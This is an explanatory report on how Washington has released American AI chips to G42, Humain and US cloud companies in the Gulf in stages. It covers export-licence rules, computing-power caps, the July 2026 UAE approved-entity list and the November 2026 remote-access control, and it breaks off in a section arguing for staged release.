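# Staged deliveries of US AI chips to Gulf data center campuses

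## The May 2025 agreement and the export rules behind it

On May 15, 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a framework for cooperation on artificial intelligence. The framework centers on a planned data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which would be the largest outside the United States and would run on American AI chips. Washington has since approved chips for the UAE in batches, or tranches, with conditions on investment, security and reporting. This practice, called staged release, lets officials hold back a later batch. Saudi Arabia made its own chip deals the same week and has received similar approvals.

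The full text of the US-UAE framework is not public. Outsiders know about it from short official announcements and from unnamed people who described a draft to reporters, and these two sources cover different terms.

### AI chips, export licences and the Gulf

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips at issue. It sells them in generations, from Hopper (best known for the H100) to Blackwell and then Rubin. Developers connect tens of thousands of chips to train a large model, so the number of chips in a country roughly limits how much AI work anyone can do there.

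The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules on exporting AI chips. An export licence is its permission to send a specific item to a specific recipient, usually with conditions. The rules also apply to reexports from a third country and to transfers between two companies inside the same country. They cover chips made in foreign plants with American technology, including Nvidia's.

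Washington began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022. A year later it extended the restrictions to other countries, including the UAE, because officials feared that Chinese buyers would get the chips through intermediaries (Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein, 2025, *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips*). A Chinese company could obtain the chips themselves or rent computing time on them over the internet. Export lawyers use "diversion" to mean the physical transfer of chips, but the term now often covers remote rental too.

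Officials had some grounds for the worry. China is the UAE's largest trading partner, and Huawei and Alibaba Cloud both do business there. In February 2025, a single unnamed source told Reuters that organized smugglers were moving AI chips to China out of Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE. KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China* repeats the claim, which includes no quantities.

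The UAE was subject to US controls on the most advanced chips because BIS had placed it in D:4, a country group for missile-technology concerns. As BIS explained in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), it enforces its licence requirement for those chips only in D:4 and two other groups, and against companies with headquarters or parents in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. BIS removed the UAE from D:4 in July 2026 but kept the licence requirement for every buyer outside a published list of approved entities. G42's place on that list is secure only until April 6, 2027.

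### Owner, operator, host and end user

A licence names a recipient, but a large data center usually involves more than one company. Different parties may own the building, guard it, own the chips, secure the software and networks, and use the computing power, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a question-and-answer page from January 2025.

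Four roles cover most of these arrangements. The owner holds title to the chips. The operator runs them day to day and controls who can log in. The host supplies the building, electricity, cooling and usually the guards. The end user, under the export regulations, is the party that ultimately receives and uses the exported item. This definition fits a machine tool better than a cloud data center, because a bank that rents computing time uses a chip without receiving one.

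The host and the operator create different risks. A host with no access to the software can still let someone take servers out of the building, while an operator can rent servers that never move to a customer acting for a Chinese military laboratory. Counting the racks would reveal the missing servers but not who the customer is acting for.

A building on an Emirati site might have a G42 subsidiary as host, Microsoft or Oracle as owner and operator, and hundreds of companies across Asia and Africa as customers. G42 companies might also fill every role except customer.

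### G42 and the Abu Dhabi campus

G42 is an Abu Dhabi technology group chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president. The sovereign fund Mubadala, the ruling family and the American investment firm Silver Lake hold stakes, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail. Two subsidiaries matter most for chips. Khazna builds and runs data centers, and Core42 operates a cloud business on chips in the UAE, the United States and elsewhere, according to *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025). Microsoft is G42's largest customer, by the same account, and an investor with a seat on the board.

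G42's past dealings with China made it a difficult case for American officials. To allow Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment, G42 agreed to divest from Huawei and began removing Chinese hardware and selling its Chinese holdings. Hawkins and colleagues reported that some Pentagon officials doubted the break would be complete. John Moolenaar, the senior Republican on the House China committee, responded to news of the chip talks by asking for "scrutiny and verifiable guardrails" before any further agreements.

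According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data center capacity, beginning with a 1-gigawatt phase. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 will build the campus and operate it with several US companies, using nuclear, solar and gas power. The department expects US hyperscalers, companies that run very large cloud data centers, to use the campus to serve a region with nearly half the world's population.

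The first project on the list is Stargate UAE, a collaboration of G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The UAE's ambassador in Washington gave its size as 1 gigawatt, with 200 megawatts planned for 2026, in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025). A later embassy article, *Pax Silica and UAE-US Partnerships*, gave 2026 as the date for the campus's first 500 megawatts. The embassy has an interest in making the project look fast, and capacity described as "online" may refer more to powered buildings than to working chips.

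### The national caps of January 2025

The Biden administration had planned to regulate AI chip exports to the Gulf through a worldwide rule with published limits. BIS issued that rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 13, 2025, a week before Biden left office. It divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips without a cap, while China, Russia and other countries of concern remained barred. Most countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier and could buy up to a limit.

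BIS did not write that limit as a number of chips. It used total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

990 × 16 = 15,840 TPP

The rule's text, in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), allowed each middle-tier country 790 million TPP. At 15,840 TPP per chip, that is just under 50,000 H100s, which agrees with the round figure in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). This allowance was the total for 2025 through 2027. A government could have it doubled by aligning its export controls and technology security with Washington's. Orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no licence and did not count toward the allowance.

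Fifty thousand H100s would fill only a small part of the Abu Dhabi campus, but the rule gave companies a way past the national cap. A company that accepted a set of security commitments could apply to become a validated end user, with its own allowance that did not count against the host country's. American and allied cloud companies could get a worldwide version of this status, which let them place up to 7% of their total AI computing power in any single middle-tier country. A company such as G42 would have needed the national version, which covered one country at a time.

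The company had to meet the security standard that the US government sets for its own most sensitive cloud services, with a yearly audit by an accredited assessor. It had to end its reliance on advanced Chinese chips and networking gear, report its chip inventory and its customers to BIS twice a year, and accept inspections. It could not train the most powerful closed AI models in a middle-tier country without permission. The status also depended on an arrangement between the two governments, and BIS could revoke the status if either government withdrew.

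The rule is still relevant because the national version of this allowance grew quarter by quarter. The right-hand column below gives the TPP figures in H100 equivalents, at 15,840 TPP per H100.

| Period | Ceiling per company, per country (million TPP) | Approximate H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
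| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

The ceiling rose by about 20,000 H100s a quarter until early 2026 and by about 50,000 a quarter after that. The ceiling was a running total, so a company with 100,000 H100s at the end of 2025 could add only 20,000 in the next three months.

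This was an early form of staged release, based on the calendar. A company in good standing moved up to the next row when the quarter began, without a new review. BIS still had leverage because companies had to report their own breaches and could lose their status, and with it their whole allowance, if they failed to comply. BIS described the three-year schedule as a way to give industry predictability while limiting the largest clusters at any given time, and it declined to set figures for later years. Nothing published about the May 2025 framework contains a comparable schedule.

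Companies never had to comply with the caps. Critics at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that the caps would push middle-tier countries toward open-source models and alternative AI technology led by China, and the incoming Trump administration took a similar view. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department began rescinding the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, according to *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025), by the law firm Kirkland & Ellis. Companies would have had to comply from May 15, the day the two presidents attended the unveiling of the Abu Dhabi campus.

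The 2023 licensing requirement still applied to the UAE after the caps were dropped. Every large shipment still needed BIS's permission, but there was no longer a public figure for how much BIS would permit. The worldwide licence requirement also stayed in the regulations. More than a year later, BIS still described it in the Federal Register as a rule that it enforces only in part.

### Reported terms and announced terms

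On May 13, 2025, Hawkins and colleagues reported that the UAE might import 500,000 of the most advanced chips on the market each year to 2027, a widely quoted figure leaked by people familiar with the talks. One-fifth would go to G42 and the rest to US companies building data centers in the country.

Two days later Reuters published a more detailed report, carried by the Malay Mail, based on two sources of its own. The arrangement would start in 2025 and last at least through 2027, perhaps until 2030. G42 would get 20%, and companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would divide the rest. For every facility G42 built in the UAE, it would have to build a similar one in the United States. A working group, still to be formed, would decide what counts as an advanced AI chip and what security the recipients must provide.

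Both reports described a draft that could change, and one of the Reuters sources spoke of growing opposition inside the US government. Later accounts often omit this caution. On May 16, Patel and colleagues were already calling the figure a guaranteed import quota. Because the two newsrooms reported the same size and split, those terms were probably in a draft that week, though the newsrooms may have shared sources. Their reports don't show whether the terms were in whatever the governments signed.

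The official announcements from the White House and the Commerce Department did not mention giving the UAE more advanced chips, according to the Reuters report on KSL. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) does not mention it either. The four-paragraph text promises joint commitments, US security standards and a working group within 30 days. The figure of 500,000 chips a year, the 20% share and the end date therefore come only from unnamed sources.

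The US government officially confirmed in 2026 that the framework concerns chip supply. In an April statement, reported in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026), the State Department committed Washington to "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance". BIS also tied its July rule to the framework. As far as the public record shows, neither text links the annual figure to the framework.

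The U.S. Department of Commerce's release partly matches the split between G42 and US companies. The department stated that the campus's computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers", and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, added that American companies would operate the data centers. The release gives no percentages. The phrase about approved providers leaves room for Core42, which is consistent with a 20% share but equally with other shares. A majority for US companies may not amount to American control.

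An official text contains an altered version of the matching term. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the UAE committed to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE. The reported draft required G42 to build matching facilities one for one. The published wording instead binds the UAE, lets it meet the commitment through funding alone, and compares total size without pairing facilities or setting dates. It may also be broader, since "those in the UAE" could include data centers that Microsoft or Oracle run.

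Read literally, the commitment would oblige the UAE to fund 5 gigawatts in the United States if the campus is completed. By comparison, Patel and colleagues counted two American sites for Core42 in May 2025, of 10 and 70 megawatts, although other Emirati money can count too. Because the commitment sets no dates, nobody can say on a given day whether the UAE is behind, which makes it hard to use as a condition for any particular delivery.

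The security terms are the vaguest part of the agreement. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations with those of the United States and to protect American technology from diversion. The two governments also agreed to strengthen "know your customer" checks, in which a cloud provider verifies who is renting its machines. None of the announcements specifies what a G42 data center must do to comply.

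### What 500,000 chips a year would mean

If the reported terms hold, G42 will get 100,000 chips a year, a fifth of the 500,000 total, and US companies will get the other 400,000.

The Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, uses a rough figure of 500,000 chips per gigawatt of computing, or 2 kilowatts per chip, which is enough to cover a share of the cooling and networking. At that rate, the reported quota would fill one gigawatt of data centers a year, with 200 megawatts for G42 and 800 for US companies.

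| Reported duration | All chips | G42 | US companies | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 500,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 1 GW |
| 2025 through 2027 | 1.5 million | 300,000 | 1.2 million | 3 GW |
| 2025 through 2030 | 3 million | 600,000 | 2.4 million | 6 GW |

One full year's quota would fill the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, and five years' quotas would fill all of it. An agreement lasting to 2030 would bring in more chips than the campus could power, so some would have to go to other sites in the country or replace older machines. G42's yearly share would use 200 megawatts, the same amount Al Otaiba said Stargate UAE planned for 2026, although no public statement connects the two figures.

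The Middle East Institute's figure is a round number. Newer generations of chips tend to draw more power each, so a gigawatt would support fewer of them and the campus would fill sooner.

All of this assumes that everyone means the same thing by "chip". Nvidia's Blackwell processor contains two pieces of silicon in one package, and the company's GB300 module joins two such packages to an ordinary processor. G42's "100,000 chips" could therefore mean 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 packages, depending on whether the count is of pieces of silicon, packages or modules. If the 2-kilowatt figure applies to a package, the same quota would need 100, 200 or 400 megawatts.

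The other uncertainty is how powerful each chip is. Hawkins and colleagues reported that G42 could buy the equivalent of 1 to 1.5 million H100s over the life of the deal. At 100,000 chips a year, G42 would buy only 300,000 chips in three years, so each would have to be equivalent to between 3.3 and 5 H100s. The estimate was evidently based on Blackwell or later generations.

Hawkins and colleagues put G42's total at around four times what the Biden rule would have allowed it, a comparison that can mislead. On the same estimate, the total would be 20 to 30 times the national cap of 50,000 H100s. The lower multiple fits the ceiling of 320,000 that a single company could reach by 2027 after accepting the security commitments. They seem to have assumed that G42 would qualify for that ceiling, which was far from certain given its history with Huawei.

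The 2025 rule capped total computing power, so a country buying chips worth four H100s each would have exhausted its 790 million TPP after about 12,500 of them. TrendForce, citing CSIS, noted that such caps may in effect shrink as hardware improves. A quota of 100,000 chips instead allows more computing power with each new generation. The draft as reported referred to the most advanced chips on the market each year, so the computing power allowed to the UAE would have risen with every Nvidia release without any new decision in Washington.

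Measuring in computing power narrows the arguments but does not end them. MP-IDSA's *Computational Resource Control*, an Indian defense institute's brief on the 2025 rule, points out that Nvidia advertises two speeds for the H100. The higher speed assumes that the chip can skip calculations involving zeros, and it is about twice the lower. With the higher speed, the rule's published formula gives a national cap of roughly 25,000 H100s. The Biden White House's figure of 50,000 works only with the lower speed, which is good evidence that officials intended the lower one.

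According to Reuters' sources, the May 2025 framework left the definition of a chip and the security requirements to a working group. The governments had promised to set up that group within 30 days, but it did not meet until March 26, 2026, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026) and Bloomberg Government. By then the Commerce Department had approved chips for G42.

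## What has been released since October 2025, and on what conditions

Microsoft had export licences for AI chips in the UAE before the May 2025 framework existed. Other American companies got theirs in October 2025, and G42 followed in November. Since July 2026 G42 has needed no licence, though that permission expires in April 2027. At most of these steps the US government published who could receive chips, and sometimes how many, but it has published very little about what the recipients had to do first.

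### Licences for American companies

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, described the company's investments in the UAE in November 2025. He said that licences from the Biden administration had let Microsoft build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the country, in a mix of A100, H100 and H200 chips. He also said that in September 2025 the Trump administration licensed the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, as GB300 chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

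The A100, one generation older than the H100, has a TPP of 4,992, compared with 15,840 for the H100. Microsoft's two allotments therefore equal about 6,800 and 19,000 H100s. Together they are roughly half of the 50,000 H100s that the Biden rule would have allowed the whole country through 2027.

Smith said the licences carried cybersecurity and national security conditions, but neither Microsoft nor BIS has published them. More is known about Microsoft's arrangement with G42. When Microsoft invested in G42 in April 2024, it said a binding agreement with both governments backed the deal. The deal also gave Microsoft the right to audit how G42 used its technology, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* (2026).

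In October 2025, press reports citing unnamed people said BIS had issued the first licences under the May framework. The licences reportedly covered Nvidia shipments to American companies with projects in the UAE, including Oracle, but not to G42. BIS reportedly approved them after the Emiratis drew up plans for matching investment in the United States. No official figure for the number of chips has appeared, and it is not public whether Microsoft's September licences count toward the same reported quota.

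If those reports are right, this is the clearest case on record of the US government withholding chips until the UAE acted, in this case by making plans. US officials had to judge how firm those plans needed to be, and they have not explained how they did so.

### The November 2025 approvals for G42 and Humain

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorized sales to G42 and to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department made the approvals conditional on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025).

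The department did not publish the requirements, so outsiders do not know what G42 has to report, how often, or to whom. They also do not know whether G42 had to meet the requirements before the first chips shipped, or could receive the chips first and comply afterward. Only the first arrangement would test G42 before delivery.

Diplomacy probably affected the timing. The approvals came a few hours after Donald Trump hosted the Saudi crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, at an investment forum (Hancock, 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). A Middle East Institute memo, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (Soliman, 2026), called the sale a core component of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy". The two companies are regional rivals with different histories, yet they received the same quantity on the same day. Separate security reviews could have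 led to this, with officials holding the results for the visit, but a political decision to treat the two countries equally seems more likely.

The approval sets its limit in computing power, as the Biden rule did and the leaked quota did not.

The unit is still ambiguous because people use "GB300" for both Nvidia's two-package module and a single package. G42's limit could be 35,000 or 70,000 packages.

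Electricity use offers a rough way to choose between the two counts. In January 2026, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE online, according to TNW. A later plan by Humain and Nvidia pairs about 27,000 processors with up to 84 megawatts, or about 3.1 kilowatts each, presumably including cooling and networking. At that rate, 35,000 packages would need 109 megawatts and 70,000 would need 218. At the Middle East Institute's lower figure of 2 kilowatts, they would need 70 and 140 megawatts. The larger count comes closer to 200 megawatts at either rate. This is only an inference, because Xiao may have meant more or fewer chips than the November approval covers, and Humain may be buying a newer generation.

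Under the leaked terms, G42 would get 100,000 chips a year. If those terms counted packages, G42's first approval allows either 35% or 70% of one year's share, depending on how the approved chips are counted.

### Deliveries and the first 200 megawatts

An approval lets a company order chips, and the chips may arrive many months later. As far as the public record shows, none of the US government, the UAE government, G42 or Nvidia has published a count of the chips delivered to the UAE in 2026.

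The dates for Stargate UAE give some indirect evidence. In September 2026, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, reported that the first 200 megawatts were due to come online before the end of the year. On November 17, IT Business Net's press-wire article *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026) still described that capacity as "supposed to be live this year". The UAE embassy had earlier given 2026 as the date for 500 megawatts. In early December there was no public confirmation that any of the site was running.

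War may explain part of the silence, since a company whose site could be attacked has good reason not to announce which buildings contain servers. Iranian attacks in March 2026 damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that showed a map of Stargate UAE and presented the site as a possible target. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the map was accurate and that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

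The attacks have also changed the plan for the campus. Four of Reuters' six sources said that the 5 gigawatts would probably go into a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 10-square-mile site. Officials were considering air defenses and underground halls, and mountain sites for the most sensitive data. Two sources expected the first phase to go ahead at the original site with some added protection. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned.

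The US-UAE working group first met in the same month as the attacks on Amazon's data centers. After the meeting, the State Department promised continued chip access in a statement that referred to "demonstrable security compliance", which implies that the UAE or its companies must provide evidence that they comply. The statement did not specify who would judge that evidence or by what standard, and it did not make any particular shipment conditional on the result.

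The evidence may be the common operating picture, a monitoring system for G42's clusters that Jacob Helberg, an undersecretary of state, had described to Congress by February. No public text connects the system to the working group's statement.

### How the July 2026 rule works

On July 10, 2026, BIS stopped requiring licences for chips going to UAE government agencies and to the companies on its approved-entity list.

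The rule, published in the Federal Register, does this in three steps. First, BIS removed the UAE from D:4 and from D:3, a similar group concerning chemical and biological weapons, and added it to A:5, a group of close partners that includes South Korea and many European states.

Adding the UAE to Country Group A:5 would by itself have freed every buyer there from the licence requirement for advanced chips, because BIS was not enforcing the requirement in A:5 countries. BIS therefore named the UAE in the requirement, so buyers there still need a licence, unlike buyers in South Korea.

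BIS then exempted shipments from the licence requirement if the ultimate consignee and all end users are either UAE government agencies or companies on the list. The ultimate consignee is the party abroad that takes final delivery. A listed company can't take delivery on behalf of an unlisted one, because the unlisted company would be an end user. The purchaser and any intermediate shipping agent don't have to be on the list.

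Oracle could send servers to its Emirati subsidiary and run them there without a licence, because Oracle is on the list and its entry covers subsidiaries. If the subsidiary planned to hand some of those servers to an Emirati bank to run in the bank's own building, the exporter would need a licence, because the bank would be an end user.

A bank that rents time on Oracle's servers probably does not have to be on the list, because BIS has held since 2009 that supplying computing power through the cloud is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains this position, which BIS narrowed for Chinese customers in November 2026.

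### Who is on the list

All UAE government agencies, including the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces, qualify to import the chips without a licence. State-owned corporations and the agencies' contractors and grantees do not. The leaked May 2025 terms divided the chips between G42 and American companies and gave the Emirati military no share. There is now no published limit on how many the military can import.

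G42 and Core42 are the only Emirati companies on the list. The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. The American companies may also use License Exception Strategic Trade Authorization, a standing permission that covers many other controlled goods, and BIS gave the example of thermal cameras for guarding data centers. G42 and Core42 may receive only the computing items.

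Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank, three of the companies behind Stargate UAE, are not on the list. Nvidia can still sell chips to a listed company, but a shipment to any of the three for its own use in the UAE would need a licence.

Whether the list covers Khazna, G42's data center subsidiary, is less clear. One entry names Group 42 Holding and G42 Cloud Technology, and another names Core42, but neither extends to subsidiaries as the American entries do. An exporter asked to deliver servers to Khazna as the ultimate consignee would do well to ask BIS first. The address column is blank, so the list does not tie G42's approval to the Abu Dhabi campus or any other site. If the campus becomes a network of sites, nothing in the list would require a new approval for each one.

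Other companies can apply to join by asking BIS for an advisory opinion. The secretary of commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS must notify the company within another five days and, if the request is approved, start adding it. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) calls this an entity-specific approval framework, which is fair, since each new commercial applicant gets its own decision.

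The Pentagon has no stated role in that decision, though the departments of Defense, State and Energy can all review an ordinary export licence application. In 2025, some Pentagon officials doubted that G42 had broken with China, so their absence could matter for an applicant with a similar past. The secretary of commerce can still consult them.

BIS promised to assess US interests case by case for the Strategic Trade Authorization, including the applicant's compliance capabilities and track record. The rule refers to the same procedure for chips but sets no separate criteria.

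Separately, BIS intends to review favorably any licence applications for chips and servers involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. MGX still has to apply, so BIS can attach conditions to its chips.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule's text contains no annual cap on chips, no 80/20 split between American companies and G42, and no test that one delivery must pass before the next can go ahead. BIS described the rule as consistent with the May 2025 framework, which may still impose such limits, but whether it does is not public. For example, G42 could have accepted an annual cap in a private agreement, or the two governments could have dropped the cap.

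The security conditions are similarly uncertain. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) notes that approved parties may receive chips without a licence or a licence exception. BIS normally writes its conditions for a buyer into the licence. The reporting duties attached to the November 2025 approval presumably still apply to the chips G42 bought under it, but the July rule attaches no similar duties to the chips G42 has bought since. Any such duties would be in an unreleased document.

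BIS expected the rule to reduce licence applications by about 50 a year across all the goods it covers. Even a few applications can involve many chips, since one approval covered 35,000 for G42. Each application also let officials review the recipient's record before more chips left. For listed companies, the remaining opportunities for review are the April 2027 expiry and any decision by BIS to change the list.

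BIS gave mostly alliance-related reasons for the change. *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's standing as a major defense partner, its support for Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran) and its commitment to preventing diversion. On chips, the agency noted that the UAE had "reaffirmed" its promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure.

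BIS did not give the amount invested so far or cite an inspection or a compliance report from G42, though officials may well have seen better evidence than they published. The Emirati trade minister, Thani Al Zeyoudi, said that month that the country was ahead of schedule on its pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, according to TNW. That pledge covers much more than data centers, so his statement does not show whether the UAE has matched the capacity it is building at home.

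### The April 2027 expiry and G42's ownership

G42's and Core42's approval expires automatically on April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Some law-firm notes give a different date, but April 6 is the date in the regulation.

BIS explained in its introduction to the rule that, to stay on the list, the two companies must either "become U.S. companies" by that date or apply through the same 30-day procedure as anyone else. BIS did not define the phrase, which could mean moving the headquarters to the United States, incorporating there, or having mostly American owners. The heading for the eight American companies refers to where a company has its headquarters, so BIS may have meant moving the headquarters.

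The wording of the regulation is stricter than the introduction. It does not mention becoming a US company, so even if G42 became American-owned, the approval would lapse on April 6 unless BIS acted first. BIS presumably would, since it invited the change.

In July 2026, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. By September, Bloomberg had cited unnamed sources as saying that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. Another option was to establish a new company in the United States. The executives had made no final decision, and G42 declined to comment on confidential discussions.

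The two options fit different readings of the phrase "U.S. companies", which suggests that G42 may not know what BIS would accept either. American ownership would remove the fixed expiry date that makes a multi-year construction project hard to finance. It would not make the permission permanent, because BIS can amend its list, and a later rule could remove even Microsoft. TNW therefore goes too far in arguing that American ownership is attractive because it is the only arrangement that does not need renewing.

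The approval's expiry on April 6 also gives G42 a reason to hurry. The approval has no published cap, and G42 has no assured access after it ends, so its safest course is to take delivery of as many chips before then as Nvidia can supply and its buildings can power. The rule does not require G42 to give up chips it already has when the approval ends. A private cap or delays at the campus would limit the rush.

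### The November 2026 rule on remote access

BIS noted in July that companies on the list are still subject to part 744 of the export regulations, which restricts exports according to what the goods are for and who will use them. In November 2026 it added a control to that part, describing it as a way to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around chip restrictions (BIS, 2026).

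The new control applies when an exporter knows that chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau, China or another arms-embargoed country. Such an export now needs a licence anywhere in the world. BIS set the threshold at 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In H100s, this is:

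12,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 758

G42 could provide that much computing power to a Chinese customer using only a very small part of its first 200 megawatts. If it did, an exporter who knew would need a licence to send more chips to that data center, even though G42 is on the approved list. This follows from the July and November rules together, though the announcement of the November rule does not mention the UAE or G42.

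The control also covers changes of use after chips arrive. A data center that served only Emirati customers when it received its chips can come under the rule later if it takes on a large Chinese customer. BIS adds together the computing power of "linked" data centers, which share resources and balance work between them, so splitting a Chinese customer's work among several Emirati sites would not keep it under the threshold if the sites operate as one system.

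Data centers that already provided this much computing power to such companies have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that do not obtain one may face future export restrictions. For any G42 data center subject to this deadline, it would fall seven weeks before G42's own approval expires.

The November rule closes a gap left by the July rule. For the four months between them, G42 could import chips without a licence, while BIS's published position was still that cloud access was generally not an export. The November rule also states that some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were already unlawful, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. No public evidence shows that G42 rented chips to Chinese companies in those months, and its private commitments may have forbidden it.

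The November rule also formally rescinded most of the January 2025 rule that set the national caps. As far as the public record shows, BIS had not issued a notice extending, shortening or replacing G42's April deadline by early December.

### Humain at the end of 2026

Humain does not yet have the kind of access that G42 received in July. The approved-entity list covers only the UAE, and Saudi Arabia remains in Country Group D:4, so Humain can buy only what BIS has licensed.

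On the day of the November 2025 approval, Humain said it intended to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times the 35,000 it was allowed. Elon Musk also announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain.

The next concrete plan was much smaller. In October 2026 Humain and Nvidia agreed to deploy about 27,000 processors with up to 84 megawatts of capacity, starting in the last quarter of the year, with larger deployments planned from mid-2027. Of that capacity, 50 megawatts (about 60%) are for an American customer that the companies did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

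The 27,000 processors would fit within the November 2025 approval if Humain has not used much of it and the new chips are no more powerful than GB300s. There is no public statement that they come from that approval. The larger deployments of 2027 would almost certainly need another approval.

Both Gulf companies also face uncertainty in Washington. After Jensen Huang's downfall as head of Nvidia in November 2026, members of Congress renewed efforts to add several chip-control bills to the annual defense policy bill, including the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act. Soliman told Hancock that the deals with G42 and Humain rest on agreements between governments and should survive Huang's exit. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment expected Nvidia to honor its contracts and pay more attention to compliance and end-use checks.

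### Each release and the condition before it

The table lists conditions that officials or companies have described, or that reporters attributed to unnamed sources. It is not public whether recipients of the licences and approvals through November 2025 had to prove compliance before the chips shipped.

| Date | Recipient | Quantity | Known condition | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 framework | Microsoft | 21,500 A100 equivalents | Cybersecurity and national security terms, unpublished | Microsoft's own account |
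| September 2025 | Microsoft | 60,400 A100 equivalents | Security terms, unpublished | Microsoft's own account |
| October 2025 | US companies, including Oracle | Not published | Emirati plans for matching investment in the United States | Press reports from unnamed people |
| November 19, 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Security and reporting requirements, unpublished | Commerce Department; Bloomberg |
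| November 19, 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents | Security and reporting requirements, unpublished | Commerce Department; Bloomberg |
| July 10, 2026 | UAE government agencies and eight US companies | No published limit | UAE reaffirmed its matching investment | Federal Register; BIS |
| July 10, 2026 | G42 and Core42 | No published limit until April 6, 2027 | UAE reaffirmed its matching investment; to stay listed, the companies must become US companies or reapply | Federal Register; BIS |

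## The case for releasing chips in stages

In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 buy 35,000 chips, well short of the 100,000 a year in the leaked terms. A small first tranche limits what Washington can lose, much as a bank limits its risk by lending a new borrower a small amount first. How the recipient handles those chips gives officials evidence for deciding whether to release more, and the prospect of more chips gives the recipient a reason to comply.

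In *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a report for the New Lines Institute think tank, Hussain (2026) explicitly argued for releasing chips in stages, proposing that Washington tie each year's imports to the UAE's cooperation on regulation and base the size of future shipments on its compliance so far. US officials have made parts of the same case, usually while arguing about other issues.

### A small first tranche

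If G42 passed all of its first 35,000 chips to a Chinese customer, Washington would lose control of those chips, but not of the 300,000 due over three years under the leaked quota. The Biden rule set quarterly ceilings for a similar reason.

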